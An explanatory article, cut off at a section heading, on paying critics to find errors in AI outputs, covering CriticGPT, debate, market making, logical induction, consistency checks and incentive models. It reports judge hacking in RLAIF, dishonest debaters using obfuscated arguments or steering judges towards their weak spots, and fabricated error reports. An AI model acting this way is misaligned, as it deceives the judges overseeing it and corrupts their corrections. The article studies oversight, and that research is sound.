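# Paying critics to find errors in an AI system's outputs: effects on self-consistency, and how the payment is gamed

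## What a reward-for-criticism scheme is and what self-consistency means

A reward-for-criticism scheme rewards a critic for finding errors in an AI model's output, and uses the critic's findings to correct the model. The model is usually a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can answer questions, write code or state probabilities. The critic may be a member of the public seeking a cash prize, a second model trained to find errors, or a copy of the model being criticized.

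Interest in paying critics comes from a shortage of good checkers. Developers train today's assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a paper from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argued that this method reaches a limit once even experts cannot reliably tell whether an answer is right. Paying for criticism is a way to get more checking, but a scheme can increase the number of reported errors without reducing contradictions, and it can reduce contradictions without producing more true answers.

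### The loop

The scheme runs in five steps:

1. The target model (the model under criticism) gives an answer.
2. A critic alleges an error in it.
3. A judge, who may be a person or another model, accepts or rejects the allegation.
4. The sponsor pays the critic for an accepted allegation.
5. The developer corrects the target model.

McAleese and colleagues give an example of the first two steps. ChatGPT, the target, was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory named "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques, pointed out that a user could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name. For the third and fourth steps, contractors rated such critiques, another model learned to predict their ratings, and the predicted rating became the critic's reward.

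That training changed only CriticGPT. ChatGPT would keep writing the same faulty function until someone used the critiques to change it too, so improvement depends on the fifth step. A firm that pays for valid reports and files them away knows about more errors but hasn't improved its model. Editing one answer corrects only that answer, while retraining may also correct answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

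Some designs weld payment and correction together. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model play both the answerer and the critic on mathematics problems. A second, weaker model acted as judge and voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the answerer, the answerer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and both scores then adjusted the model that had played the two parts. A successful criticism therefore counts against the kind of answer that provoked it, and nobody has to decide separately to act on it. (Whether the adjustment is an improvement still depends on the judge having been right.)

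### Self-consistency and three tests for it

Self-consistency is agreement among a model's own answers, and a tester can check it without an answer key. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. The tester asks questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the model's answers satisfy it too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such relations for models that state probabilities. Three of them convey most of the idea. In these relations, F(P) is the probability that the model gives to a claim P.

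- A claim and its negation must share out the whole probability: F(P) + F(not P) = 1. A model that gives 0.5 to "Trump will be elected" and 0.7 to "someone other than Trump will be elected" overshoots by 0.2.
- A paraphrase must get the same answer: F(P) = F(Q) whenever P and Q mean the same thing. Fluri and colleagues asked in two wordings whether Cavendish bananas would fall below half of world banana exports by 2035.
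- A conjunction must fit its parts: F(P and Q) can be no larger than the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and no smaller than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 (or zero, if that sum is negative). With rain at 0.7 and wind at 0.6, "rain and wind" has to lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

The same tests work for a model that only says yes or no, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A failed test proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves fairly little, and Fluri and colleagues compare it to software testing, where finding no bugs doesn't guarantee that there are none.

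Self-consistency failures are easy to find, at least in small models. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, put claims and their complements to Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable language model, inside a simulation of people exchanging opinions. The paired probabilities summed to 1.18 on average instead of 1. Averaging can also understate a model's inconsistency. On 48 real fact-checking claims, the average excess over one was 0.19, but the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.33, because sums above one partly cancelled sums below it in the first average. A tester who wants to know how often a model contradicts itself has to measure each pair before averaging.

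### Consistent and wrong

Accuracy is agreement with the facts, which is another matter. For probabilities the usual yardstick is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Consider a model that answers 0.5 to everything. It passes all three tests above, and as Imel and Qi point out it scores 0.25 on every question regardless of the truth. It has told the user nothing. (A longer list of tests would catch it. One of the ten relations requires the probability of "P or Q" to equal that of P plus that of "Q without P", and here that means 0.5 = 1.)

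A model's answers can also be consistent but false. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim and every rewording of it, and 0 to its negation, so no set of questions will expose a contradiction.

Real models show a milder version of this. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) placed irrelevant sentences before test questions to see whether the answers changed. On a high-school statistics test, they found a cluster of questions on which the 16 models they studied tended to stick to wrong answers. A critic paid only for catching contradictions would earn little on those questions.

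Consistency is some evidence of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns, and the models that contradicted themselves least also tended to forecast best (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orderings). But this result compares different models, and a better model may simply be better at both, so making one model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

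*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses "self-consistency" in a different sense, to mean majority voting. The model works through one question many times, and the most common final answer is kept. This works well on arithmetic, where it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. But majority voting compares answers to the same question, whereas the three tests compare answers to different questions, and a model can answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across questions. In one of Imel and Qi's experiments, Qwen3-4B saw a record of what had happened and returned the same number in all 80 tries at each request, but its answers for a claim and its complement were still inconsistent. Majority voting could not have fixed this, because the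 repeated answers were already identical.

### Counting good and bad criticisms

Critics need their own measures, such as precision and recall. Suppose an output contains 10 real errors, and a critic reports 20, of which 8 are real. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. A critic who reported only one error, and was right about it, would have a precision of 100% but a recall of 10%.

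Both numbers matter once someone acts on the reports. If the judge accepts all 20 reports and the developer revises the output in response to each, the developer fixes 8 errors, leaves 2, and rewrites 12 correct passages, possibly making them worse. A sponsor who counted reports would conclude that the output had twice as many errors as it does.

The 12 false reports are fabricated critiques, which allege errors that do not exist. A trivial critique is correct but makes no difference to the quality of the answer, and precision as defined here does not penalise it. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors rate critiques for invented bugs and nitpicks, as well as for whether they caught a particular known bug. Longer critiques tended to catch more real bugs but were also more likely to contain invented bugs and nitpicks, so a scheme that raises recall will often lower precision.

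Recall is also hard to measure because usually nobody knows how many errors there are to find. McAleese and colleagues addressed this by paying contractors to plant bugs in ChatGPT's code and record each one. This gave an exact count of the planted bugs, but they were on average more severe and harder for people to spot than the errors of ChatGPT's own that human raters had already caught. A critic's recall on planted bugs may therefore differ from its recall on natural ones.

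According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people chose it to measure once rewards depend on it. In a reward-for-criticism scheme, the measure is whether the judge accepts a criticism, which stands in for whether the error is real.

### When the payee is a model

Paying a model means giving it a reward during training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from people's ratings, either directly or through a model that predicts them, which is how OpenAI trained CriticGPT. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the score comes from a model acting as a judge. This is cheap enough to repeat on a very large scale, which creates many chances for training to reinforce outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly.

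Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model using rewards from a weaker judge, with no critic. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. The model had learned judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of by being right. The researchers could detect the decline only because their mathematics problems had known answers, which they had withheld from training. Without known answers, the rising reward would have looked like success.

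Debate is an attempt to help the judge. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed, two models see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, and Irving and colleagues left it to experiment whether this holds in any given setting. Later designs, including that of Kenton and colleagues, often let one model answer and the other attack. (Some researchers also use "debate" for a round-table of models that settles matters by majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the two, since the second kind has no judge to persuade.)

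To test whether an opponent helps, experimenters need a comparison without one, usually consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, so the comparison has some bearing on ordinary use.

The comparison with consultancy also favours debate. In the standard set-up, which *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) follows, the experimenters assign the consultant its answer, and in many experiments that answer is wrong half the time. A consultant assigned answers this way will mislead judges more than one that gives its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) notes that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason,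 and also tests "open consultancy", in which the model picks its own answer. A win over open consultancy, or over a judge working alone, is stronger evidence for debate than a win over standard consultancy.

### Who the critic is

The critic takes four main forms. A bounty hunter is an outsider who reports defects under a sponsor's stated rules and is paid for reports that qualify. A trained critic model, such as CriticGPT, writes critiques for a training reward. An opponent in a debate earns a reward by beating the answerer before a judge. A trader in a market treats the model's stated probabilities as prices and bets against them.

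Unlike the others, the trader can prove a contradiction by arithmetic, with no judge to flatter or mislead. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election. A trader can sell, for 60 cents each, one ticket that pays a dollar if the Democrats win and another that pays a dollar if the Republicans do. That brings in $1.20, and at most one ticket can pay out, so the trader keeps at least 20 cents whoever wins. No such riskless bet exists against the forecaster who is certain of the 150% rise. The trader can still bet that the forecast is false, but can't collect until the actual stock prices are known.

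## Theory that paid criticism can work: betting markets and debate

Betting is the clearest case in which paying a critic provably works, because a trader can profit from a model's contradictions without knowing any of the true answers. However, betting is only proven to make the model's answers consistent. To make them true as well, theorists have had to add something, such as a steady supply of proofs or a judge who answers small questions correctly even when the judge can't answer the large one.

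### Selling both sides of a claim

Suppose a model prices a claim at 0.60 and its negation at 0.55. At those prices, a trader can sell one ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and another that pays $1 if it is false. The trader collects $1.15, pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.15 either way. If the prices summed to only 0.90, the trader would buy both tickets and gain $0.10. A set of bets that one side is certain to lose is called a Dutch book. In works published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

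The trader's profit equals the size of the contradiction, which makes it a convenient fee for a critic. (Researchers also use this profit to measure contradictions in real models' forecasts.)

The trader's profit disappears once the prices of the claim and its negation sum to 1, but many pairs of prices meet that condition. Cutting each price by 0.075 gives 0.525 and 0.475, and cutting only the negation's price gives 0.60 and 0.40. A developer could also choose 0.99 and 0.01. The trader earns nothing from any of these pairs, so has no reason to prefer one. If the claim is false, the correct prices are 0 and 1, and none of the three pairs is close.

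The equal cut slightly improves the pair's average Brier score whether the claim is true or false. The score falls from 0.231 to 0.226 if the claim is true, and from 0.281 to 0.276 if it is false. Cutting only the negation can make the score worse, since it rises from 0.281 to 0.36 if the claim is false. A sponsor who pays critics to find contradictions, and lets the developer repair them in whatever way is easiest, could end up with a more consistent model that forecasts less well.

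### Logical induction

A contradiction between a claim and its negation is easy to find, but others run through long chains of claims that nobody has yet noticed are related. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked what would happen if every reasonably fast trading program could bet against a reasoner's probabilities forever. They studied uncertainty in mathematics, where a reasoner can be unsure of something, such as a distant digit of pi, merely because working it out takes time.

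Each day the reasoner posts prices for shares in mathematical sentences and must buy or sell at those prices. A share is worth a dollar if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems as it proves them, like a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database.

The traders are computer programs. A trader sees the day number and the history of prices, then issues orders to buy and sell. Its running time may grow only polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the day number. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because the market includes sentences such as "my price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents this sentence is true and everyone should buy it, and at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, whereas one that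 shifts gradually has some price in between at which it does neither.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader has risked a limited sum. After that, every share still costs 50 cents but is worth a dollar, so the profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader *exploits* the market when its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. They calculate these gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings under every outcome that the proofs so far haven't ruled out.

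A trader can exploit prices even on sentences that never pay out. Suppose "A or B" has been proved, but neither A nor B can be proved alone. The trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At least one of the two is true, so the shares are worth at least $10 together. If the reasoner keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. The profit is certain, as in the 0.60 and 0.55 example, even though no proof will ever show which sentence is true.

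A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader exploits, and the consequences follow by asking what a trader could do if they failed:

- Prices settle down. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- Provable sentences approach a price of 1, and refutable ones approach 0. Otherwise a trader could keep buying theorems at a discount.
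- If two sentences provably exclude each other, the price of "A or B" approaches the price of A plus the price of B. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the dearer one.

In the limit, then, the prices obey the laws of probability. Where there is a proof, they also converge on the truth, because the reasoner must pay a dollar on each share once the proof is published. Where no proof ever arrives, the criterion requires the prices to be consistent with one another, but not to match the true answer.

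Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that prices can reflect a pattern before its individual cases are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and the program takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. Running the program proves each single case. A logical inductor eventually assigns a high probability to the *n*th case by day *n*, however long the program would take to finish. Otherwise, a trader who had spotted the pattern could buy shares in the later cases cheaply and profit when they were proved. Critics who notice a regularity can therefore move the prices to reflect it well before anyone verifies the individual answers, as long as the answers are eventually verified.

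For any single trader, the algorithm can find prices that limit the trader's gain on day *n* to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its gains add up to less than a dollar over all time. To handle every trader at once, the algorithm gives each a budget, scales down its trades so that later traders on the list carry less weight, and admits the *k*th trader on day *k*. It then combines all their orders into those of a single trader and sets prices that limit that trader's gains in the same way.

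This takes far too much computation to run on anything like a language model. The list of traders includes every efficient program, and the algorithm in the proof finds each day's prices by brute-force search through possible price lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

The guarantees are also asymptotic: they describe what happens eventually, with no useful bound on when. The criterion forbids unlimited profits for traders but allows the reasoner any finite loss. A reasoner could give 100% to each of two contradictory claims for the first million days and still qualify, as long as traders did not go on profiting forever. A sponsor therefore cannot use the theorem to calculate how much consistency a given budget for critics will produce. The sponsor would also need a judge like the deductive process, which may be slow but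 never publishes a falsehood, and a reasoner that always accepts its verdicts. Few questions that people ask a chatbot have such a judge.

### Market making: betting on what a person will think

In Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), a person's considered opinion takes the place of proof. The proposal trains two models. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

1. A predictor states the probability that a person will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
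2. An adversary writes an argument meant to move that prediction as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again.
4. The two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing.
5. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The predictor's reward depends on how well its predictions match the person's final view. The adversary's reward at each step is the distance the prediction moves, so an argument that moves it from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2 earns 0.3. After training, the developer keeps the predictor to answer questions and discards the adversary.

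Hubinger compares the predictor to a market maker who posts a price, and the adversary to a trader who can change the person's opinion, which the price forecasts. The adversary earns a reward for any argument that moves the price, so a stable price should already reflect every argument the adversary could make, including those it never had to write out. The developer gets a forecast of what the person would think after hearing everything relevant, without the person having to hear it all each time.

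The scheme needs a *myopic* adversary, one that chooses its argument based only on the reward for the present step. Katja Grace had earlier suggested buying the truth from a liar by paying whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would not work because the liar would do best to release the information in tiny pieces. Hubinger accepts the difficulty, but he thinks that most training schemes require myopia anyway and that myopia over one step is easier to check than myopia over a whole conversation.

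Critics of the proposal still doubted that training would reach a stable price. In one example, a person has to estimate how many of 100 tossed coins landed heads, can look at only one coin at a time, and counts every unseen coin as half a head. If the predictor gives the true total from the start and never changes its answer, the adversary earns nothing. If the adversary reveals coins at random, and sometimes reveals nothing, the predictor can't know which coins the person will see, and each new coin shifts the person's estimate by about half a head. The adversary therefore does better when the predictor remains uncertain. Hubinger answered that an adversary that considers how its own policy shapes the predictor's training isn't myopic in the sense he intended, but he had no training method that would guarantee that kind of myopia.

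A more basic objection is that the procedure converges on whatever persuades the person, because the truth affects the outcome only through their final judgment. Suppose the question is the sum of 100 numbers, and the adversary writes: "I picked two at random and got 20 and 30, so the total should be about 2,500." It actually chose two of the largest, and the total is nearer 1,000. If the person believes the message and no later message changes their mind, the predictor will settle on 2,500, and the prediction will be stable even though it is wrong. One reader gave the extreme example of a message that makes the person run out of the room. No later argument could have any effect, so the price would be perfectly stable.

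Hubinger replies that the scheme also rewards exposing lies. If a false argument moved the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, the adversary can earn the same 0.3 by exposing it and moving the prediction back. He proposed giving the adversary a saved copy of itself from the earlier step, to cross-examine for contradictions. But the adversary earns this reward only if the person finds the correction more convincing than the lie, and Hubinger acknowledges that this may not hold for some questions. The scheme needs a judge who would reach the truth after hearing all the arguments, which is a weaker requirement than knowing the truth beforehand but still a strong one.

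### A version with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version on existing language models. They prompted one model to play both parts, without further training. As the market maker, the model gave a judgment, its reasoning and a probability. As the trader, it wrote an argument meant to shift that probability as much as possible. The exchange stopped after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the final judgment with that of the first.

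Accuracy rose on average, but the gains depended heavily on the model. On each of five tests, the seven Qwen models gained an average of between 6 and 10 percentage points. One of them, with 14 billion parameters, gained 20 points on questions about fairness. The five OpenAI models gained an average of 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and about 1 or 2 points on most of the other tests, but lost an average of 1 point on the fairness questions. Across the nine non-Qwen models and five tests, accuracy fell in 20 of the 45 combinations.

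It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the adversarial argument, because the baseline was the model's first answer, and a model asked simply to think again might also have improved. The stopping rule was also loose. It counts probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.62 as stable, although the answer has changed from no to yes. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides, and that every question had a known yes-or-no answer. They measured accuracy and did not test whether the models contradicted themselves less.

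Their experiment also left out the person whose final opinion the predictor is trained to forecast in Hubinger's scheme. It used the model's own last answer instead, so the result concerns whether a model can usefully argue with itself.

### Paying for information about information

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, identified a reason paying for an immediate change of mind can go wrong even if every message is accurate. Suppose a buyer gives an event a 10% chance, and a seller has two facts. The first raises the buyer's estimate to 40%, and the second adds context that lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems when she reads it, she will pay more for the first fact alone than for both together, so the seller earns more by leaving out the context. Even after reading everything she paid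 for, the buyer is badly informed because she doesn't know what the seller withheld.

Market making partly solves this problem, since a later argument can earn a reward for supplying the context. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh address the problem during the sale. Their buyer sends a language-model agent to inspect each piece of information before deciding whether to pay for it. Meanwhile, sellers may offer further information that bears on that decision, then information that bears on whether to buy that further information, and so on to a fixed depth.

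An agent can choose badly if it forgets facts it has bought. In one example, it must choose between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Boiled legumes are best, rice is unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and a seller at the next level offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the fact about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy, and then forgets it, the best meal it can choose is rice. In the recursive inspection protocol, the agent keeps the facts it bought at every level, so it can choose the boiled legumes.

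Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that a buyer who has not yet seen the offers would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other in which decisions rest only on purchased information. They also give a counterexample to the stronger claim that the buyer always makes the best decision given all the information in the system. Their judge is idealised, in that she updates her beliefs perfectly and already knows how reliable each kind of message is. Persuasive falsehoods cannot fool such a judge on average, so the proof does not address the main worry about market making, which was that the judge could be fooled. They also built a mechanism for training AI models along these lines. It extends Hubinger's proposal beyond yes-or-no forecasts, but they describe it as still imperfect.

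### The argument for debate

A judge in a debate doesn't have to consider every argument, because an opponent can point to the weakest part. Irving and colleagues argued this by analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems.

Two debaters might argue over the sum of 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6 and 9, which is 37, before a judge who can only look up one number or add two numbers. The dishonest debater claims that the total is 40 and has to give subtotals for the two halves that add up to 40, say 17 and 23. The honest debater accepts the 17 and disputes the 23. The dishonest debater splits the 23 into 5 and 18, and the honest debater disputes the 18. The dishonest debater then splits the 18 into 6 and 12, but the judge can look up the last number and see that it is 9. With 1,024 numbers, ten rounds would be enough.

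The judge never checks the rest of the sum. If the opponent accepts a subtotal, the judge can accept it too, because an opponent who gains from any error would have disputed a wrong one. In market making, nobody's acceptance is evidence that a subtotal is right, so in the basic version the adversary would have to show all 1,023 additions before the person had reason to believe the total.

Hubinger responded to this comparison by letting the adversary cite the predictor's own answers. For example, the adversary can justify the sum of a list by citing the predictor's sums for each half. If the predictor is right about short lists, it has to be right about longer ones too. This method runs into difficulty when nothing guarantees that one question is simpler than another. A critic in the same discussion gave the example of an adversary that justifies the wrong answer "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the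 predictor's equally wrong answer "2 + 5 = 8", and could justify the second by citing the first.

In general, a judge who hears a single uncontested argument can handle a class of problems called NP, in which a short proof of the answer can be checked quickly. For example, it may be hard to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, but once someone supplies them, checking is easy. Debate lets the judge handle a class called PSPACE, which covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical case is deciding whether a player can force a win in a board game of limited length, because a winning plan needs an answer to every possible reply. Theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

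*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a game. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge applies a fixed rule to the transcript to decide who wins. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a rule under which the proposer can always win with the right answer but can't guarantee a win with a wrong one. This requires the judge to apply the rule without error and the debaters to play perfectly. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, perfect play would take a computer an impossibly long time.

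### Obfuscated arguments, and two replies

Assuming perfect play leaves out a practical problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might present an argument of 1,000 steps with one flaw, without knowing where the flaw is. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the judge will find it sound 999 times out of 1,000, so the dishonest debater will usually win.

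The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because some true conclusions have only long arguments. Nor can the judge accept the opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest opponent could say that about a valid argument. In the addition example, the honest debater could always tell which half was wrong. The problem arises when a debater can recognise a false conclusion much more easily than find the error that leads to it.

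Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras gave one reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). They consider tasks with a definite procedure that is too long for the judge to carry out but manageable for a model. The dishonest debater has to write out the steps. The honest debater runs the same procedure and points to the first step where the two records differ, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater's work grows only modestly with the length of the procedure, even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power.

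This result needs a judge who answers each elementary question correctly. Where the answers involve chance (as when different people would judge a step differently), small errors in those answers must also make little difference to the outcome. The larger restriction is that there must be a procedure to follow. A model that recognises a faulty proof or a bad business plan from long experience may have no record of a procedure to compare, and obfuscation does the most harm in those cases.

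*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, relaxes that requirement. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks a smaller claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the 1,000-step example, the estimator could give every step a probability of 0.999. If errors in the steps are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being sound. To win, the prover has to show that one of those estimates is badly off, but a prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which estimate to challenge.

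The protection also works against an honest prover with a valid 1,000-step argument, who faces the same estimates. Each is too low by only 0.001, which is hardly worth disputing, but together the errors are enough to get a true conclusion rejected. The theorem therefore assumes *stability*: the conclusion must not change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument from several independent lines of evidence can meet this condition, but a long chain that fails if any step fails does not. The judge still has to be right about the simplest claims. How many of the questions people care about have stable arguments is an open question that a proof can't settle.

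### When debaters have to learn from the judge

These results assume that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in training they have to work this out from successive verdicts. Lechner and colleagues analysed this as a learning problem. In each round the proposer answers a new question, the two debaters argue, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules the judge might be using but not which one, and nobody tells them the true answers.

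Lechner and colleagues show that worst-case loss is a poor basis for rewarding the critic. A critic can't win against a correct and well-argued answer, and in the worst case it faces one every round. Every critic therefore looks equally good by this measure, including one that always concedes. Their example of the harm has one question, two possible answers and two possible arguments. The judge decides correctly after the strong argument, whatever the critic says, but accepts the critic's verdict after the weak one. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic always concedes, the proposer wins, has no incentive to change, and repeats the mistake forever.

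The solution is to count only the losses the critic could have avoided, which learning theorists call *regret*. A critic with no regret always opposes the weak argument, and in the same example the expected number of mistakes drops to at most 1.5, however long training lasts. A sponsor paying for criticism should therefore penalise a critic for letting a refutable answer pass, but not for finding no errors in a correct one.

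Even with the better reward, making debaters oppose each other isn't always best. In another constructed example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while two debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that researchers study cooperative training more closely. They chose the examples to prove that such gaps exist, so we can't infer from them how often the gaps would occur in real training.

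Their findings about unreliable judges matter more for paid criticism. Suppose a learner needs *d* mistakes to master a problem with a perfect judge, and the judge then gives corrupted verdicts in *k* rounds. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees the true label after each attempt, the number of mistakes is roughly *k* plus a smaller term. In debate, there are problems for which it grows with *k* times *d*. One of their examples is easy with a perfect judge, as debaters make fewer than 9 expected mistakes over any length of training. With *k* corrupted verdicts on average, every strategy makes at least 1.5*k* expected mistakes, even if the debaters cooperate perfectly. A few errors do so much damage because the debaters learn only from the verdicts, and one bad verdict can rule out the correct rule.

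Lechner and colleagues also question the analogy with complexity classes. They argue that a model's advantage over people probably comes more from what it has learned about the world than from an ability to solve extremely hard computational problems. If so, a judge may follow every step of an argument and still be unable to tell whether its premises are true.

### The case for juries

One response to an unreliable judge is to use several. The standard argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority verdict of three judges is right 78% of the time, and that of eleven judges is right 92% of the time. Since a few wrong verdicts can spoil much of what debaters learn, a sponsor might gain a good deal from paying for extra judges on each dispute.

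The gain from a larger jury depends on each judge being right more often than not and on the judges' errors being independent. On a misleading question, where each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right just 25% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. If all the judges share the same misconception, they will vote the same way and the extra votes add nothing. Critics and debaters can also influence which questions reach the jury. A debater who knows of one kind of step that all the judges get wrong can steer the argument towards it, and the judges' 70% average accuracy across all steps is then a poor guide to whether the verdict is right.

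Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from a single judge model. Repeated votes like these cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A jury can correct it only if its members make different mistakes.

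## Theory of how critics and models game the payment

A critic who is paid for accepted criticisms has to convince the judge, either by finding a real error or by inventing one, which may take less effort. Whether inventing errors is profitable depends on how often false reports fool the judge, what the critic loses when a report is rejected, and what exactly the sponsor pays for.

### When a false report pays

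Suppose the judge accepts a report with probability P. The critic earns b if the judge accepts it, loses f if the judge rejects it, and spends c on writing it in either case. The report is worth sending when

bP − f(1 − P) > c

A critic who is paid $100 for each accepted report and spends $2 writing each one can profit from fabricating errors if the judge wrongly accepts 5% of fabricated reports and rejection carries no penalty. Each fabricated report brings in $5 on average, for a profit of $3. A thousand of them would earn the critic about $3,000 and leave the developer with about 50 false corrections. With a $10 penalty for each rejection, the critic would lose an average of $6.50 per fabricated report.

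The same penalty fails with a weaker judge. If the judge accepts 20% of fabrications, the critic still makes an average of $10 on each one, and the penalty must exceed $22.50 to make fabrication unprofitable. If the judge accepts half, it must exceed $96. A sponsor who doesn't know the judge's error rate therefore can't tell whether the penalty is high enough. Critics, like debaters, can also look for subjects the judge is weak on. If a judge who accepts 5% of fabrications overall accepts 40% of those about statistics, the penalty must exceed $63 to deter those.

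Language models have made fabricated error reports cheaper to write. If each costs one cent and there is no penalty for rejected reports, fabrication is profitable when the judge accepts more than one in 10,000. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules that software bounty platforms have introduced since 2023, largely in response to floods of poor AI-written reports.

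Penalties also deter honest critics who aren't sure. By the same inequality, a report is worth sending when P exceeds (c + f)/(b + f). That threshold is 2% with no penalty, 11% with a $10 penalty, 20% with $22.50 and 51% with $100. A critic who sees a possible error and gives the report a 15% chance of acceptance will send it if there is no penalty, but not if the penalty is $22.50. If the error could cost the developer thousands of dollars, the developer would probably have wanted to hear about it. The penalty also screens reports by how likely the judge is to accept them rather than how likely they are to be true, and a real error that is hard to explain may have a lower P than a convincing fabrication.

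In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive the same inequality for models in training. A solver answers questions, and an auditor decides whether to send each answer for a full check. In their basic version the check always reveals the truth, so P is the share of answers that are wrong, and the solver's behaviour determines that share. They assume the solver gains something from persuasive wrong answers, as it might if human raters preferred a confident guess to admitting ignorance.

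At a reward of $100 and a cost of $2, auditing is profitable as long as more than 2% of answers are wrong. Below that it loses money, so auditing declines and wrong answers increase again until the error rate settles at 2%. A $10 penalty for false alarms raises that rate to 11%, and a $22.50 penalty raises it to 20%, so a penalty large enough to stop fabrications may also let many more real errors through. Punishing the solver more harshly doesn't change these error rates, because fewer audits are then enough to deter the solver, and the auditor audits less.

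Training won't necessarily settle at this balance, and Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting both sets of rewards during training. The developer then has to keep measuring the results and can't fix the payments in advance.

### What each payment rule invites

So far the critic has earned a flat sum for each accepted report. Other rules change which kind of cheating is cheapest.

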